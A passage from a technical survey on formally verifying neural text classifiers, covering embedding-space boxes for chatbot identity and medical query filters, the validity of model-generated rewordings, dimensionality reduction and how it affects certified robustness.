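If a developer verifies regions for the class "asks whether the chatbot is human", any sentence in them with a different meaning causes a false alarm. For example, a user who asks about enjoying conversation is told that the chatbot is an AI. If the developer verifies regions for "ordinary chat", the classifier is certain to miss any identity question that falls in one, and the chatbot may claim to be human. A filter for dangerous requests may likewise block harmless requests that fall in a region verified as "dangerous" and admit dangerous ones that fall in a region verified as "safe".

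Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter must catch, and they consider false alarms tolerable. However, training on the boxes made false alarms much more common. If the test set has equal numbers of both classes, like the full dataset, N flags a fraction r(1/p − 1) of the sentences that aren't identity questions, where r is its recall (the share of identity questions it catches) and p is its precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct).

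This rate rose from about 4% to 17% with the 22-million-parameter encoder, and from about 3% to 66% with a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder. A filter that intercepts two thirds of ordinary messages would make a chatbot nearly useless, even though it catches 99.8% of identity questions.

### What people thought of the rewordings

Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences to find out how often rewording changes the class. The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3, and said whether the label was still correct. The table gives their answers about the label, with the first annotator's figure before the slash. "Rule-based" covers the character and word edits.

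| Rewordings | Pairs | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, rule-based | 110 | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 50 | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical, rule-based | 80 | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 50 | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

Vicuna's rewordings were the most fluent, with at least 94% rated perfectly grammatical, but on the robot data they were also the most likely to change the label. Good grammar therefore does not show that a rewording is valid.

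The annotators gave similar totals but often disagreed about individual sentences. Their agreement on labels was only 0.29, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. For Vicuna's robot rewordings, one annotator rejected 10 of the 50 labels and the other rejected 12, so the number rejected by at least one of them is between 12 and 22.

A rewording can be close in meaning and still change the label. One original question about computers with emotions ended "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" Vicuna reworded the question as "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as similar, but changing "you" to "it" turned a question about the chatbot into one about computers in general.

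A rewording can also change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. Vicuna reworded "Where did my period go??" as if the user had mislaid an object, but a medical filter should still catch the result. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity, although adding "not" to a film review would usually reverse its label. Whether a rewording is valid therefore depends on the task.

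### Do newer models reword better?

Models newer than Vicuna probably make fewer mistakes. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 profiles made from people's tweets. GPT-4.1 classified 97.6% of the paraphrases as keeping the meaning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 92.0% that way, so the average failure rate was 5.2%.

These judges were models and may be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025) found that language models often accept paraphrases so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. It responded by tightening the instructions, keeping only paraphrases with a score of 5, and checking the procedure against human judgements. Human annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) found mistakes even when a model was asked only to change prepositions. For example, "the family with young kids" became "the family alongside young kids".

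Even a low error rate can spoil many boxes, because one bad rewording is enough to spoil a box. Vicuna supplied about four rewordings of each robot question. If each had an independent 20% chance of changing the label, 59% of the boxes would contain at least one that did. At 5.2%, 19% of the boxes still would. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five automatic rewordings of each exam-style question, and its researchers could exclude the few bad cases. With boxes, researchers can do this only before they build the box.

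### Filtering the rewordings

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings automatically by discarding any whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's. For vectors of length 1, this keeps only rewordings whose embeddings are less than about 0.89 from the original's. With the smallest encoder, the filter kept 99% of the word edits to positive robot questions, 88% of the character edits and 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings.

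It isn't clear that the filter removed the right sentences. It discarded about one in eight of those with typing errors, most of which a reader would probably accept, and nobody compared its decisions with the annotators' labels. The choice of encoder also affects how many sentences pass, since the largest one kept 82% of the same Vicuna rephrasings.

The filter also relies on the encoder, whose mistakes are part of the problem. It keeps a sentence with a different meaning if the encoder places it close to the original, and it discards a faithful paraphrase if the encoder places it far away, so the box loses the kind of sentence it was supposed to cover.

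Casadio and colleagues also measured shared wording with ROUGE-N, which counts matching sequences of N words. Its precision is the share of the rewording's sequences that occur in the original, and its recall is the share of the original's that occur in the rewording. Vicuna's "Do you take pleasure…" shares only "you" and "a" with the original, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 2/10. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" scores 9/10 against the version without "not". Because the score reflects wording, a faithful paraphrase can also score very low, as they acknowledge.

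They report that filtering raised Vicuna's average ROUGE-1 recall on the robot data from 0.281 to 0.635, and suggest that the filter mainly removed rephrasings shorter than the originals. But the filter kept 67% of the rephrasings, so even if all the others had scored zero, the average before filtering would have been 0.67 × 0.635 = 0.43, not the reported 0.281. The two averages probably come from different calculations, and they don't support any conclusion about what the filter removed.

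### Counting embedding errors

An embedding error is a sentence of another class whose embedding falls inside a verified region. Casadio and colleagues also use the term for a metric. Let S₁, …, Sₗ be regions meant for one class, and let V be a set of embeddings of sentences from other classes. Then

embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ that contain at least one vector in V) / l.

For example, if one of four boxes contains sentences of the wrong class and the others contain none, the embedding error is 25%, whether that box contains one such sentence or ten. They therefore also report false positives, the share of V that falls inside any of the regions.

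For V, they used 40,270 rewordings of negative robot sentences and 12,709 rewordings of non-medical questions. The table shows results for the smallest encoder after adversarial training, with Marabou as the verifier.

| Measure | Robot, unfiltered | Robot, filtered | Medical, unfiltered | Medical, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | 15.92% | 21.89% | 70.61% | 73.47% |
| Positive rewordings in proved boxes | 19.00% | 21.65% | 70.05% | 70.60% |
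| Boxes with an embedding error | 1 of 3,400 | 3 of 3,400 | 0 of 989 | 0 of 989 |
| Negative rewordings in proved boxes | 72 | 101 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering made the boxes smaller and easier to prove, but the number of boxes with embedding errors rose from one to three. This may be due to chance or to Marabou proving more boxes. Only proved boxes seem to count as errors, but the error rate is calculated over all boxes, so a network with few proofs automatically gets a low rate. Dividing by the number of proved boxes instead gives about 0.2% before filtering and 0.4–0.5% afterwards.

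One bad box can also affect many sentences. Before filtering, a single box contained all 72 negative rewordings. These came from at least five different sentences, since each negative sentence had at most 16 rewordings.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but less severe than feared, since the highest embedding error was 0.09%. However, the metric misses the example they use to introduce the problem. Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation is a rewording of a positive question, so it inherits the positive label and never enters V. If it falls inside a proved box, it counts as a success towards generalisability. The annotators' judgements suggest that more than half of the robot boxes could contain a rewording like this, compared with the 0.03% or 0.09% given by the metric. That estimate is rough, since it comes from 50 sentences and assumes that the errors are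 independent.

The zero for medical questions is more encouraging, but it is based on only 1,052 different non-medical questions. When no errors occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% here. The rate could also differ for questions from outside Reddit.

Some of the errors on the robot data may come from the dataset's labels. The sentence "are robot you you a" is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, although reordering the words of a positive question could produce almost the same string. The question about a computer with emotions is also labelled negative, although it seems to ask whether the chatbot is human.

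### When one word changes an entailment label

Word lists can also contain invalid rewordings, especially in entailment tasks, where small differences in meaning matter. In a film review, replacing "good" with "best" leaves the sentiment positive. In an entailment task, however, the premise might be "They ate off their good plates" and the hypothesis "They used their good plates". Replacing "good" with "best" in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because good plates aren't necessarily the best ones.

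Some of these effects follow simple rules, which *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses to generate test sentences. Replacing a word with a synonym usually gives an equivalent sentence. Replacing it with a broader term gives a sentence that the original implies, while a narrower term gives one that implies the original. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018), swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" between premise and hypothesis changed entailment to neutral, because not every bridge is a footbridge. The researchers therefore labelled all their altered examples by hand.

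Negation reverses the direction of these rules. "There is a footbridge" implies "There is a bridge", but "There is no bridge" implies "There is no footbridge". A fixed list that allows "bridge" to replace "footbridge" is therefore valid only in some sentences. Jia and colleagues allowed changes only in the hypothesis, which avoids some complications but not this one.

A network can also be too stable, keeping its prediction when a word change alters the correct label. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) replaced single words so that the correct label was usually contradiction, for example by changing "five" to "seven". A network with the decomposable attention design, which Jia and colleagues later used for certification, correctly labeled only 53.5% of the number changes and 41.6% of one group of antonym changes.

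Changing both texts in the same way can avoid some of these problems. In *MERGE* (2025), "yellow" becomes "teenage" in both the premise and the hypothesis, so a teenage dog running in a field still implies a teenage dog running outdoors. The meaning of both sentences changes but the label doesn't, and the example received the top rating for preserving the inference.

### Is robustness to substitutions robustness to meaning?

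La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that the notion of robustness verification researchers borrowed from work on images is too narrow for language. A proof for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but doesn't cover "an enjoyable thriller". It may also cover "the movie was bad" if the replacements come from neighbouring word vectors.

A proposed alternative, semantic robustness, starts with a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, that generates new texts whose correct labels are known. A model with ordinary accuracy p is semantically robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. With p = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model needs an average of at least 0.85. The rule may change the correct label, so a sentiment classifier has to label "the movie was good" as positive and "the movie was not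 good" as negative.

A network that calls every text positive passes any ordinary robustness check, but it gets every negated version of a positive review wrong.

To test whether training for provable robustness helps classifiers handle meaning, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained sets of 20 small sentiment classifiers with and without IBP. They tested these on template sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. The table gives average accuracy (guessing would give 50%), and "FC" means a fully connected network.

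| Sentences | FC, ordinary | FC, IBP, ε = 0.001 | FC, IBP, ε = 0.01 | CNN, ordinary | CNN, IBP, ε = 0.001 | CNN, IBP, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

IBP training gave no consistent benefit. The CNNs improved on negation, but only to about chance. The 63.5% accuracy on sarcasm is unreliable because accuracy varied enormously between networks.

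The experiment doesn't directly test training on word lists. It used cubes with ε of at most 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across, and such cubes probably contain no second word. Training on synonym lists might have different effects, although it probably wouldn't teach a network about negation. Some template labels are also debatable, such as the positive label for "This horror movie is not very bad".

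BERT had no robust training but did much better than the small networks on negation (79.3% accuracy), mixed sentiment (69.7%) and sarcasm (about 84.5%). Its accuracy on ordinary film sentences was 90%, about the same as theirs. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes mainly from pretraining on large amounts of text.

### The case for a narrow specification

*The King is Naked* convincingly warns against reading too much into a certificate, but certificates are still useful. Jia and colleagues call robustness to substitutions "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. One of their ordinary networks changed its label when "found" was replaced with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than…". That is a fault however well the network handles sarcasm, and a proof can rule it out for every combination of listed words. Semantic robustness is an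 average over test sentences, so it can't rule out a failure on any particular one.

Training for this narrow guarantee also made the remaining errors easier to anticipate. The IBP-trained CNN was originally over 70% confident in the correct class for only 14% of the reviews where the genetic attack succeeded, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. A developer using the IBP-trained CNN could therefore catch many of the vulnerable reviews by sending low-confidence ones to a person.

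A person can also inspect an exact specification. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 25,611 words had neighbours, with at most eight each, so there were at most about 205,000 replacements. Checking them all would be a lot of work but possible, and it would catch pairs such as "good" and "bad".

Word pairs would have to be checked in context, because many substitutes work only in some sentences. Annotators for *Swords* (2021) judged the substitutes in an earlier benchmark in context and found 75.7% unacceptable. A reviewer can at least see which words a list permits and remove the bad ones, but a box around sentence embeddings doesn't come with a list of the sentences inside it.

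## How the choice of representation trades cost against meaning

A box around sentence embeddings is hard to inspect, but verifying it takes much less computation than verifying word boxes, because one sentence embedding is far shorter than a sequence of word vectors. The table compares the options for a 20-word sentence, assuming a vocabulary of 30,000 words, 300 numbers per word vector and 768 per contextual vector, as in the smaller BERT.

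| Representation | Inputs to the verifier | What a proof covers | What stays outside the proof | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vectors | 600,000 | The whole network, for listed substitutions | Unlisted words, and changes of length or order | Which word stands where, with no similarity between words |
| Word vectors | 6,000 | Every layer after the lookup, for listed substitutions | Unlisted words, and changes of length or order | Similarity of use, with opposites often close and context ignored |
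| Contextual vectors | 15,360 | The layers that come after these vectors | The layers that compute them | Each word's sense in its sentence, and word order |
| Sentence embedding | 384 | A small classifier, inside stated regions | The encoder, and where it places new sentences | Topic and much detail, though distance reflects negation poorly |
| Shortened sentence embedding | 30 | A small classifier, inside stated regions | The encoder, the shortening, and where new sentences land | Mostly what varies a lot across the dataset |

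One-hot vectors require the most computation and offer no advantage over word vectors. The lookup x = Eᵀv is linear, so it maps the convex hull of the listed one-hot vectors to the convex hull of the corresponding embeddings, and the verifier can start from the embeddings' hull instead.

With contextual vectors, changing one word in a 20-word text moves all 20 vectors, so it is hard to say which region of the vector space corresponds to a list of synonyms. To cover the synonyms, a verifier has to start from the token embeddings and work through the attention layers. This has mostly succeeded only for networks of about three layers.

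### From 6,000 inputs to 30

Twenty words with 300 numbers each give a classifier 6,000 inputs. The classifier N that Casadio and colleagues verified takes 30 inputs, so its first layer of 128 units has 3,840 weights. With 6,000 inputs, the same layer would have 768,000.

This saving comes from leaving the encoder out of the proof. The encoder has 22 million parameters and N has 4,226, so the verifier examines about 0.02% of the system's parameters. But someone has to run the encoder on each new rewording to check whether a box contains it, whereas word boxes contain every permitted text by construction.

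### Shortening by principal components

The encoder outputs 384 numbers, so something has to reduce them to 30. This is most likely principal component analysis (PCA), which *ANTONIO* (2023), a description of the software behind these experiments, names as its method for shortening embeddings. The stated reasons are faster training and verification, and tighter bounds. PCA works as follows:

1. Subtract the average embedding from every embedding in the dataset.
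2. Find the direction u₁, a vector of length 1, that makes the average of (u₁·x)² as large as possible. This is the direction in which the embeddings vary most.
3. Among the directions perpendicular to u₁, find the one with the most variation, and continue until there are 30.
4. Replace each embedding x with the 30 numbers u₁·x, …, u₃₀·x.

Apart from its first step, PCA is the same calculation as the rotation that Casadio and colleagues apply to their boxes. If they fitted PCA and the rotation to the same sentences, the rotation would change almost nothing, because PCA already lines the data up with the axes. The rotation could still help if they fitted it to the positive sentences alone.

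The following made-up example shortens embeddings from two numbers to one.

| Sentence | Embedding | Along u₁ | Along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| The drug is not safe | (1, 3) | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| The bridge is safe | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| The bridge is not safe | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Here u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The average squared value is 8 along u₁ and 2 along u₂, so keeping only u₁ preserves 80% of the variation. But it also gives "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" the same number, 2.83, so no classifier that uses only this number can separate them.

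PCA doesn't use the labels, so it discards a small difference even when the task depends on it. Encoders often place a sentence close to its negation, so PCA may discard the difference between them. A classifier trained on the full vectors may recover a distinction that cosine similarity misses, as Adeola's did, but that distinction may be gone once PCA has shortened the vectors.

For the robot questions, the loss of meaning seems limited. Whether a sentence asks about the chatbot's identity is a large difference that recurs throughout the dataset, and N was about 94% accurate on unseen sentences with only 30 numbers. This accuracy doesn't show that the representation preserves finer distinctions, such as the one between "does that make you a computer" and "does that make it a machine".

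Shortening the vectors also changes which sentences a box contains. In the original space, a box with limits in 30 directions has none in the other 354, so a new rewording is much more likely to fall inside than if all 384 were limited. With seven vectors per box and independent coordinates, the chance of falling inside, estimated earlier at 0.02% for 30 coordinates, would drop to about 10⁻⁴⁸ for 384. Without assuming independence, keeping the risk of a miss at 5% would take 15,359 rewordings for 384 coordinates, compared with 1,199 for 30. The missing limits also make it easier for sentences with the wrong meaning to fall inside.

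### Measuring what survives

*Evaluating Unsupervised Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Pretrained Sentence Embeddings* (2024) describes the standard way to measure how much meaning an embedding keeps. The method takes pairs of sentences that people have scored for similarity, embeds each sentence separately, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. Spearman correlation then measures how closely the ranking of pairs by cosine similarity matches the ranking by human scores, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

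By this measure, embeddings can be much shorter and score almost as well. *On the Dimensionality of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) introduced a two-step training method for short vectors, which scored 76.57% with 768 numbers and 76.46% with 128.

PCA loses more. In the same experiments, its average accuracy on seven classification datasets fell from 74.73% to 71.06% and then to 67.40% as the vectors got shorter. Accuracy fell from 68.00% to 48.20% on one dataset but rose from 62.13% to 64.28% on another. At 32 numbers, close to the 30 that N takes, the trained method beat the best conventional method by 5.73 points on similarity and 8.96 on classification.

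A good correlation is also weak evidence that an encoder captures any particular distinction. If only 20 of 1,000 test pairs differ by a "not", an encoder could ignore the word and its ranking would hardly change. A developer who shortens embeddings for a safety filter should therefore test the distinctions the filter depends on.

### Embeddings trained to be cut

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, trained networks whose vectors can simply be cut short. If L is the usual training loss and x₁, …, xₖ are the first k numbers of an embedding, training minimises a sum such as

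L(x₁, …, x₆₄) + L(x₁, …, x₁₂₈) + L(x₁, …, x₇₆₈).

The first 64 numbers have to work on their own, so training puts the information most useful for the training task there. Some current encoders, including EmbeddingGemma, support this. For most encoders, the task is matching texts on the same subject, which doesn't require information about a "not" to be in the first 30 numbers. Cutting the vector could therefore delete the same distinctions that PCA can delete.

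Embeddings also have limits that no training method can remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search engines that return the k documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's embedding. They showed that the number of dimensions in the embeddings limits which sets of k documents any query can return.

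Suppose each embedding is a single number and three documents have the values 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query returns 1 and 3 as the top two. With two numbers per embedding, the documents can be placed at the corners of a triangle around the origin, and then any pair can be the top two. Larger collections with more varied queries need longer vectors.

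A search engine has to handle any question about its documents, but N only has to separate two classes. This result suggests that a short vector that works for one filter may fail for another. It doesn't imply that 30 numbers are too few for N, because a single number is in principle enough to separate two classes.

### The maximal safe radius

Shortening word vectors also affects robustness. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which every vector within distance ε of an embedded text gets the same label as the text. This equals the distance from the embedded text to the classifier's decision boundary. The certified radii in earlier sections are lower limits on it, and any replacement word that changes the label gives an upper limit.

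A classifier's decision boundary can be much closer to a word than the nearest word on the other side. In the toy vocabulary, "good" is (0.9, 0.2) and "terrible" is (−0.8, 0.3). If a classifier answers "positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero, the maximal safe radius at "good" is 0.9. Even a perfect verifier could not certify a larger radius, although the nearest word that changes the label, "terrible", is 1.70 away.

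La Malfa and colleagues used linear bounds to calculate lower limits for small convolutional and recurrent networks, letting one word change at a time. They scaled every coordinate to between 0 and 1, so two vectors with d coordinates can be at most √d apart, a distance they call the diameter of the space. The table gives the average certified radius in Euclidean distance, and the same radius divided by the diameter. "Task" embeddings were trained together with the classifier, and the GloVe embeddings come from general text or from Twitter.

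| Dataset | Embedding | Numbers per word | Accuracy | Radius | Radius ÷ diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Task | 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 | 0.278 |
| SST | Task | 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| SST | Task | 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| IMDB | Task | 5 | 78.9% | 1.358 | 0.607 |
| IMDB | Task | 10 | 78.8% | 2.134 | 0.675 |
| IMDB | Task | 100 | 77.8% | 0.310 | 0.031 |
| IMDB | GloVe, Twitter | 50 | 75.2% | 0.143 | 0.020 |
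| IMDB | GloVe, Twitter | 100 | 77.0% | 0.177 | 0.018 |
| NEWS | GloVe | 50 | 62.5% | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| NEWS | GloVe | 100 | 70.0% | 0.018 | 0.002 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that robustness falls by one to two orders of magnitude as embeddings gain dimensions. The task embeddings show this fall, except that robustness rises between 5 and 10 dimensions on IMDB. For the GloVe embeddings in the table, the radius was larger at 100 dimensions than at 50, and it fell slightly or stayed the same only after being divided by the diameter.

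Short embeddings also produced an unusually strong kind of proof. With 10 numbers per word, the certified radius at a word in some IMDB reviews was larger than the diameter, so replacing that word with any other in the 88,587-word vocabulary could not change the label. The embedding gap doesn't matter here because the certified ball contains every word in the vocabulary.

### Can one compare distances between spaces?

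The safe radius divided by the diameter can fall even when the classifier's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a classifier uses five numbers per word and has a safe radius of 0.45. Adding 95 numbers that the classifier ignores leaves the radius and every prediction the same. But the diameter grows from 2.24 to 10, so the divided radius drops from 0.20 to 0.045.

On SST, the certified radius divided by the diameter fell about 120-fold as the vectors grew from 5 to 100 numbers. The diameter grew 4.5-fold and the radius shrank 27-fold, so most of the fall came from the radius. When distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the diameter is 1 at every length and can't contribute to the fall. On news topics, the certified radius measured this way still fell from 0.072 to 0.011.

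On the same news data, however, accuracy rose from 41.4% with embeddings of 5 numbers to 77.9% with embeddings of 100. Guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The short embeddings were probably more robust on this data partly because they didn't distinguish the texts well. This can't explain the IMDB results, where accuracy hardly changed. Looser bounds may partly explain those, since a certified radius can shrink without any change in the true radius.

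A search for actual words is a useful check because its success rate doesn't depend on the scale of the space. La Malfa and colleagues searched the 1,000 or 10,000 nearest words for replacements that changed the label, keeping only those that fit grammatically. They say the search confirms the trend, but their figures for embeddings of 50 and 100 numbers don't support this. For GloVe on the NEWS data, the share of texts with a successful single replacement fell from 96.5% to 89.7% with the longer embedding. With several replacements, the results were mixed.

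The two measures can even rank embeddings in opposite orders. On SST with 50 numbers per word, the divided radius was 0.004 for the task embedding and 0.007 for GloVe, so GloVe looks more robust. But the search succeeded on 81.1% of texts with GloVe and only 52.2% with the task embedding. (Each search used its own embedding's neighbours, so the candidate words differed.)

Comparing the certified radius with the distance to real words in the same space would be fairer, because rescaling the space changes both by the same factor. On the NEWS data, successful replacements were on average 31 times the certified radius away with 50-dimensional embeddings, and 25 times with 100-dimensional ones. These averages cover different sets of words, so they are only a rough guide, but they show no loss of robustness from the longer embedding.

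La Malfa and colleagues note that distance reflects meaning reasonably well for task embeddings but poorly for long GloVe vectors. Even after rescaling, a radius of 0.1 may therefore cover harmless synonyms in one space and include an antonym in another.

### Counting words instead

Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, avoid these problems by measuring the safe radius in changed words. Their method takes synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and looks for the smallest number of replacements that changes the label:

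1. Start with p = 1 and run the classifier on every text with p words replaced.
2. If any label changes, the answer is p.
3. Otherwise, the answer is more than p. Replace further words, most influential first, until the label changes, then undo the replacements that weren't needed. The number left is an upper limit.
4. Increase p by one and repeat.

A search stopped early still gives a lower and an upper limit. For one Yelp review, the limits were 1 and 9 after the first round and met at 3 after the third, which means that any two replacements from the lists are safe but at least one set of three is not.

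The unit is the same for every classifier and embedding, so one can compare an LSTM that uses 50 numbers per word with BERT. The lower limit comes from running the classifier on every text, so it doesn't rely on loose bounds or on vectors that don't correspond to any text.

The number of texts grows quickly with p, however. With 20 replaceable words and eight synonyms each, there are 160 texts for p = 1, 12,160 for p = 2, 583,680 for p = 3 and about 19.8 million for p = 4. Sun and Ruan therefore limited sentence length and the number of synonyms.

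They tested 1,000 sentences on BERT, which classified about 900 correctly. For more than 850 of these, the limits met by p = 2, which means that one or two synonyms were enough to change the label. The search ends quickly when a classifier is this fragile. For a robust one, it would have to work through ever larger values of p, where a proof by interval bounds takes much less computation.

### Larger encoders

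If short embeddings lose meaning, a larger encoder might help. Casadio and colleagues compared their 22-million-parameter encoder with two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For adversarial training, they used the mixed boxes described earlier, which include Vicuna rephrasings. (A footnote in the paper swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but its discussion fits the standard definitions, which the table uses.)

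| Encoder | Training of N | Robot precision | Robot recall | Medical precision | Medical recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | Ordinary | 95.68% | 91.29% | 95.23% | 93.25% |
| 22 million | Adversarial | 84.97% | 98.63% | 93.35% | 97.36% |
| 1.3 billion | Ordinary | 96.20% | 87.25% | 91.93% | 88.11% |
| 1.3 billion | Adversarial | 63.03% | 99.80% | 84.41% | 96.27% |
| 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 96.74% | 87.29% | 93.25% | 89.29% |
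| 2.7 billion | Adversarial | 60.18% | 99.80% | 86.03% | 96.56% |

After ordinary training, the three encoders had almost the same precision on the robot questions. The large gap appeared only after adversarial training, when N with the largest encoder flagged about two thirds of ordinary messages, as estimated earlier. Its precision was 60.18% and its recall was 99.80%, not far from the 50% and 100% that a classifier would get by labelling everything positive when both classes are the same size.

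The encoder's family may matter more than its number of parameters. The two GPT-based encoders gave similar results even though one is twice the size of the other. The smallest encoder comes from a different family with different training, so the table doesn't show that size is the cause.

Casadio and colleagues point to volume. The boxes from the GPT-based encoders were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger, and fewer of them passed verification. If all the embeddings have 30 numbers, this is a factor of about 54 to 68 in the width of each coordinate. (If their lengths differ, one can't compare the volumes at all, just as one can't compare an area with a length.)

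Much of this difference must come from the scale of the vectors. With the smallest encoder, boxes from word edits alone had a typical width of 0.1. The boxes here also include other rewordings, so they are probably at least as wide. A box 54 times wider would then be at least 5.4 wide in a typical coordinate. The coordinates of a vector of length 1 lie between −1 and 1, so no box around such vectors can be wider than 2. The GPT-based encoders must therefore produce longer vectors.

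Scale alone doesn't affect what a verifier can prove. Multiplying every embedding by 50 and dividing N's first-layer weights by 50 would leave N's answers unchanged, and the same boxes would be robust. But each box's volume would increase by a factor of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is nearly the whole reported difference.

The width of a box relative to the spread of the data is more informative. With the smallest encoder, the box around all the training sentences in the robot dataset had a volume of 6.14 × 10⁻⁵, or a typical width of 0.72 per coordinate. A box from word edits was therefore about 14% as wide. If this figure were much higher for a GPT-based encoder, its boxes would overlap more with sentences of the other class, and training on them would produce more false alarms. If it were also about 14%, the loss of precision would need another explanation, such as training settings that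 suit short vectors but not long ones.
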